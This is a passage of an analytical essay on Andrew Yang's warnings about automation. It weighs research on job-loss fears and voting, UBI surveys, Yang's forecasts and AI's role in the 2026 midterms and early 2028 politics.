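Ladreit found some support for this idea among people who said they had already lost a job to robots or foreign competition. When the news story gave no cause for the layoffs, they were more likely than others to favor nationalist policies. When the story said machines had caused the layoffs, the difference disappeared. This is encouraging for Yang because it suggests naming the real cause can change minds, but the evidence comes from one subgroup in one experiment. Zhang found no such change in three experiments.

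If misplaced blame explains the link between robots and Trump votes, that link gave Yang little reason to expect that warnings about automation would win those voters over.

### From factory robots to office AI

Most of this research concerns factory robots or automation in general, and its findings may not apply to AI that does office work. For AI, Antoniades and colleagues found the opposite relationship with voting. They used millions of job advertisements to measure how much AI jobs contributed to labor demand in each American county, and compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. A one-standard-deviation increase in that measure raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points.

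One explanation is that moderate voters rewarded President Biden's party for a better local economy. Another is that AI jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic. But the measure covers places where AI was creating jobs, so it is a poor guide to how people vote when AI takes their jobs, which is what Yang was predicting.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how workers see the threat of automation. The polling organization More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults for Jacobs in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research.

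About 37 percent of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, including 40 percent of white-collar workers and 29 percent of manual and service workers. Part of that gap may come from India, where the online sample was 84 percent white-collar and unusually concerned about AI. In Golin and Rauh's American survey four years earlier, workers in food service, production and transport were the most pessimistic, although high earners under 40 were already worried.

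Yang's example of a worker threatened by automation was a middle-aged trucker. A candidate making his argument in 2026 might do better with an accountant. The argument also seems better suited now than in 2020 to Yang's actual supporters, many of them young and some software engineers.

But many people who expect AI to replace them are not afraid of it. Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. Among those who expected to be replaced, about half of the workers who most valued purpose, community or status thought AI would be good for job availability in their industry, compared with 23 percent of those who worked mainly for pay. Workers were much more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics when they expected it to damage jobs across their industry. In the American and British samples, workers also rated AI as worse for society than for themselves, so the old gap between general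 and personal worry remains.

Jacobs found no significant relationship between expecting to lose one's job to AI and planning to vote for a right-wing or populist party. He surveyed people at only one point in time, so his results cannot establish cause and effect. He also did not ask respondents whether AI would decide their vote.

Jacobs asked workers about a guaranteed income, and most found it attractive. Three-quarters said they would quit their jobs for a payment equal to their current salary, while 20 percent would refuse even 120 percent of it. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept slightly less. But Jacobs's offers were far more generous than Yang's Freedom Dividend, which would have paid $12,000 a year. The lowest was 60 percent of current pay, or $36,000 for someone earning $60,000, which Jacobs treats as a typical American full-time salary.

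Borwein et al. surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that a significant portion thought AI harmed consumers and replaced workers' skills. People who held that belief tended to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, so cash may not be their first choice. Opinions already followed party lines, and Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that politicians could easily exploit the divide.

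### Whether politicians take up the issue

So far, few politicians have tried. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify those that connected the technology with work. The model's relevance classifications matched a human coder's 97.8 percent of the time.

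They found 5,317 such speeches. By a rough calculation from their figures, these made up 0.2 percent of all speeches at the start of the period and still only 0.6 percent at the end. They also classified what the speakers wanted governments to do.

| Response to AI's effect on work | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage adoption and investment | 55.2% | Help for firms, infrastructure, public AI strategies |
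| Regulate or restrict | 21.8% | Workplace safeguards, moratoriums, robot taxes |
| Train workers | 20.6% | Retraining, lifelong learning, AI literacy |
| Compensate | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Yang's answer, a universal basic income, belongs in the smallest category, and most mentions in that category concerned ordinary income support and safety nets. Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI was a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Radical-right parties, which earlier research found popular with workers exposed to automation, mostly described it as an opportunity, as mainstream conservatives did.

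Speeches are an imperfect measure of what voters care about. Politicians may avoid discussing automation because voters rarely raise it, but that may be because so few politicians offer voters a choice on the issue.

For most countries the count also covers only the lower house, so it leaves out Senator Sanders, who has become one of the most prominent American politicians to warn about AI and jobs. Chueri and Törnberg note that he warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. His forecast was as alarming as anything in Yang's campaign. But the bill he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would try to slow the technology by halting construction of new AI data centers, whereas Yang had proposed to compensate people for its effects.

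## The mayoral race, the Forward Party and later verdicts on the campaign

Six weeks after Yang left the race, Congress voted to send most American adults $1,200 because the coronavirus pandemic had shut down much of the economy. Further payments of $600 and $1,400 followed over the next year. The three payments totaled $3,200, a little more than three months of the Freedom Dividend.

People had lost income suddenly, for a reason everyone could see, and few blamed the workers, so nobody needed the automation argument to justify this money. Yang offered the White House his team's help, and Humanity Forward, a nonprofit he founded in March 2020, announced payments to 500 low-income households in the Bronx. In August the nonprofit joined The $1K Project, which gave families $1,000 a month for three months. One of the project's founders called it "a bridge to reemployment or other kinds of support",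 whereas Yang's campaign had argued that many of the jobs lost to automation would never come back.

So the payments made people familiar with getting cash from the government, but as emergency relief. In 2021 Congress came closer to Yang's idea by paying most parents up to $300 a month for each child, but it let those payments lapse after six months.

### The race for mayor

Yang was already famous when he entered the Democratic primary for mayor of New York in January 2021. He again proposed cash payments, but much smaller ones, averaging $2,000 a year for about 500,000 of the city's poorest residents, at a total cost of $1 billion a year. Only people in need would qualify, so the plan was not a UBI. The city could hardly have afforded a UBI, since paying $12,000 a year to each of its roughly 6.5 million adults would have cost about $78 billion, most of the city's budget.

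Yang led most public polls until May. In the primary on June 22 he came fourth, with about 12 percent of first-choice votes, and conceded that night. Eric Adams, a former police captain, won after crime became a leading concern in the campaign.

Yang's share of the vote was more than double his share in Iowa. But he campaigned mostly on reopening the city and relieving poverty, so neither his early lead nor his defeat measures how New Yorkers felt about automation. The lead probably came largely from name recognition, which mattered less once voters got to know his rivals.

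### The Forward Party

In October 2021 Yang left the Democrats and launched the Forward Party, which began as a political action committee, a body that raises and spends money on elections. Its platform still included UBI, along with a federal Department of Technology and term limits for Congress. But Yang now put electoral reform first, calling for ranked-choice voting, in which people list candidates in order of preference, and for primaries open to all voters.

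He had concluded that politicians had little reason to take up ideas like his. In *Forward*, the book in which he announced the party, he wrote that the system rewarded leaders for "accruing resources and retaining office" rather than for solving problems. A member of Congress with a safe seat, for example, mainly has to please the people who vote in one party's primary. Yang doubted that he could win these reforms as a Democrat. Most states that allow citizens to put laws on the ballot lean Republican, and he expected voters there to see a Democratic proposal as partisan.

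This could explain why Congress ignores a popular idea, but it explains less about Yang's defeats. Iowa's caucuses let his supporters move to a second choice, and New York used ranked-choice voting. People in both places could therefore support him first without wasting their vote, but most did not.

In July 2022 Forward merged with the Renew America Movement and the Serve America Movement. The merged party dropped Forward's platform, including UBI, but kept electoral reform. Joel Searby, its managing director, said it wanted to give elected officials flexibility instead of "a rigid, top-down platform".

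Critics thought this left the party without a purpose. Zeeshan Aleem, an MSNBC columnist, called it "an uninspiring mess lacking vision or purpose", and Natalie Shure of The New Republic asked why anyone would build a party that aimed only to exist. Some Democrats feared Forward would split their vote and help Republicans. Yang answered that it would not be a spoiler, because it would endorse Democrats and Republicans who shared its aims.

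The Forward Party is still tiny. It had 6,068 registered voters in July 2026, but that understates its following because it encourages supporters to stay registered as Democrats or Republicans so they can vote in primaries. It claimed about 250,000 supporters at the end of 2025. In November 2026 its candidate for US Senate in Colorado, Bob Chew, won 2.63 percent of the vote. In Utah, Emily Buss, its only state senator, lost her seat with 49.19 percent. Forward had never won that seat at a general election. It gained the seat in 2025 when Daniel Thatcher left the Republicans to join the party, and Buss replaced him after a party vote.

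Forward's results depended heavily on who else was running. In the three Utah legislative races where its candidate had a single opponent, the party got between 31 and 49 percent of the vote. In the other thirteen, all but two of its candidates got less than 10 percent. Many of Forward's voters in the two-way races probably chose it because it was the only alternative to the other candidate. Since the party had no position on automation, its results, good or bad, are very weak evidence about whether fear of losing work moves voters.

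### Early or wrong

When Yang dropped out in 2020, some commentators treated his campaign as a fluke by a novelty candidate who had become popular on the internet. Others expected his main idea, a universal basic income, to outlast his campaign, or thought his warning about automation was sound but too early. The pandemic payments soon gave some support to the prediction that the idea would last. Nobody could yet check whether the warning had come too early, because the job losses he predicted had not happened.

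AI has revived the argument, and *The Atlantic* has asked whether Yang was early or wrong. Conor Lynch's December 2026 essay in *In These Times*, "Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?", calls the AI industry already a disaster for workers, whether it booms or busts.

An essay from the Hoover Institution draws the opposite lesson from the factory job losses that Yang used to make his case. It argues that if someone had foreseen those losses and persuaded the government to pay a basic income, millions of displaced workers might have stayed at home, and the country would have had less medical care, fewer restaurant meals and fewer repairs. The essay adds that anyone who predicted in the past that new jobs would not replace old ones "would have always been wrong".

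The historical point is a serious one for Yang, who has to explain why AI is different. The rest of the argument is weaker. It assumes that a basic income would have kept many people out of work, but the trials Marinescu reviewed found little or no such effect. Also, even if the total number of jobs grew, the people who lost the old jobs may not have got the new ones.

Other critics accept that AI may replace a lot of work but say Yang's remedy is too small. According to a December 2025 Guardian column, excerpted in Briefly's *Why universal basic income still can't meet the challenges*, two parents with two children would be 25 percent below the poverty line if the Freedom Dividend were their only income. Giving every adult $53,000 a year, the median earnings of American workers, would cost more than $14 trillion, or about 45 percent of GDP.

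That objection is strong if most people lose all their earnings. It matters less if displaced workers find other jobs at lower pay, because $12,000 a year could make up much of the lost pay. But Yang's recent forecasts are closer to most people losing all their earnings.

### The forecasts so far

Yang has made several forecasts, and most are not yet due.

| Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over truck driving | 2018 | 2023 to 2028 |
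| One in three American workers loses a job to technology | 2020 campaign | About 2030 |
| Millions of white-collar workers lose their jobs to AI | February 2026 | February to August 2027 |
| White-collar jobs fall by 20 to 50 percent | February 2026 | Within several years |

Yang's trucking forecast looks the least accurate. He was right that companies would build driverless trucks, and Aurora began running them between Dallas and Houston in 2025. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about two million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, somewhat more than in 2019. Trucking would have to change drastically by 2028 for his forecast to come true.

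Yang concedes part of this. In South Park Commons' *Is AI about to Tear Society Apart?*, a podcast interview, he admitted that he had got the sequence wrong. He had warned truck drivers and call center workers, and now thinks he should have warned management consultants, law graduates and coders. (His 2018 list did include accounting and insurance.)

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) attributed to Yang's campaign the claim that a third of workers would lose their jobs, and the deadline for that prediction is still several years away. Yang has since made a shorter-term prediction, that millions of white-collar workers will lose their jobs "in the next 12 to 18 months due to AI" (Fore, 2026, *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose*).

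This forecast will be hard to judge even after the 18 months have passed. American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so millions of office workers could lose their jobs in that time even if AI had no effect. Judging the forecast will require knowing how many of those losses AI caused and whether the workers found other jobs.

His longer forecast is easier to test. According to Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns AI Will Displace Millions of White-Collar Workers* (2026), he expects the number of white-collar workers in the country, now 70 million, to fall by 20 to 50 percent, or 14 to 35 million jobs. Part of his evidence was a conversation with the chief executive of a technology company that was cutting 15 percent of its workforce and planned to cut another 20 percent two years later, then 20 percent again two years after that. If each cut applies to the staff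 who remain, the company would shrink by 46 percent in about four years. But one unnamed company is poor evidence for the whole economy, and technology firms are likely to adopt AI sooner than most.

Yang also pointed out that 52 percent of recent college graduates were underemployed, meaning they had too little work or held jobs that did not require a degree. Many graduates were underemployed long before ChatGPT, so the figure alone cannot show AI's effect.

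Economists have better data but disagree about how much has changed. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had predicted in 2018 that automation would become a bigger election issue, studied payroll records with two Stanford colleagues in 2025. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Martha Gimbel and her colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole labor market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found no discernible disruption.

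Both findings could be right. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they could have trouble finding work without much effect on national totals. Technology firms also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and that slump is hard to separate from the effect of AI. Both studies end in 2025 and AI has improved a lot since then, so they are better evidence about Yang's old forecasts than his new ones. By 2025, nothing on the scale he predicted had happened to truckers or office workers. On that evidence, he was wrong about truckers and may have been early about office workers.

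### What Yang proposes now

Yang still wants to give people money. In August, Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026) reported his latest proposal and his complaint that political leaders had been slow to confront the economic challenges of AI.

He also wants the government to tax AI instead of labor. Income and payroll taxes raise the cost of employing a person but not of running software, so they give firms a reason to automate. The government would also lose revenue if software replaced taxpayers. He made a similar argument for his VAT in 2020.

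Some technology executives are sympathetic to a guaranteed income. Fore reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was still "kind of excited" about UBI, and that Elon Musk, who endorsed Yang in August 2019, predicted a "universal high income". Their support may help the idea but also put off voters who distrust the companies building AI.

Yang's comments on the 2028 election have been mainly about the Democrats' failings. After their defeat in 2024, he wrote in Politico that they would avoid reform and begin "jockeying for position within the party to run in 2028". He expected more and more voters to become independents or look for alternatives such as Forward, but few had chosen Forward by November 2026.

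### AI in the 2026 midterms

Candidates in the midterms had a much better opportunity than Yang to campaign on AI, but the issue that seems to have mobilized voters most was the data centers that AI companies need.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats win key races. Several communities also voted to restrict data centers, according to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), 42 percent of registered voters said limiting data center construction was very important or the most important issue to them. People can call many issues very important, so this doesn't mean the issue decided their vote.

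Data centers have an advantage over job losses as a political issue because residents know where a data center will be built and which officials can stop it, while a worker who fears replacement may not know when it will happen or whether AI will be the cause.

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, came closest to making Yang's argument. Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) reported that he called AI the most important issue heading into Election Day and explicitly tied it to jobs and affordability. Michigan was one of the states where Yang blamed automation for Trump's 2016 victory. El-Sayed won, CBS News reported in *From "inshallah" to "alhamdulillah"* (2026).

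El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate can talk about AI and jobs and win in Michigan, but it doesn't show that the issue won him the election. His AI program was also much broader than Yang's. According to *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (Gibbons, 2026), in June he called for public ownership of a stake in technology firms and warned of "human demise". He also wanted a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence.

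His campaign published its AI plan three weeks before the election. The plan, *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), opens with security breaches rather than jobs. The campaign's website listed money in politics, household finances and Medicare for All as its three main priorities, so voters had plenty of reasons other than AI to choose him.

The 2026 midterms also went very well for Democrats. They won both houses of Congress and flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). One of those seats was in Kansas, where they had not won a Senate race since 1932. So a Democrat who campaigned on AI would have had a good chance of winning without the issue.

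The evidence from campaign spending has the same problem. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, entered the midterms on both sides of the argument over AI regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans these groups backed lost, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina. Public First, a group that favors regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

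But Curi found that Public First and its main rival, Leading the Future, had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on ads that largely avoided AI. Those ads couldn't test whether voters cared about AI, but the choice of message suggests that the groups expected other issues to be more persuasive.

### Early moves for 2028

Democrats considering a run for president are talking more about AI. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases between January and mid-October 2026. Among 21 possible candidates, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. The research firm Upswing did the analysis for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation and so has an interest in showing that the issue is popular.

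Technology had become the second most common subject of the press releases, after jobs and the economy, but the politicians mentioned it most often when discussing data centers and bans on phones in schools. Like the midterm candidates, they campaigned on technology without focusing on job loss.

The contest may broaden the issue further. Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, called AI a threshold issue for the race and argued that a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales had shown that AI affects national security as well as the economy. Democrats are still working out what to offer voters, and in November one Democratic group began a new effort to find answers to voters' concerns about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

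Vice President JD Vance, a likely Republican candidate, rejects Yang's premise. He has said that AI "will never replace human beings", and according to Stokel-Walker, he believes it could raise wages and create new industries if regulators do not interfere. Other Republicans are more cautious, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who has been among the loudest supporters of state regulation.

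Stokel-Walker profiled eight potential candidates for 2028, including Vance, DeSantis, Buttigieg and Ocasio-Cortez. Yang was not one of them.
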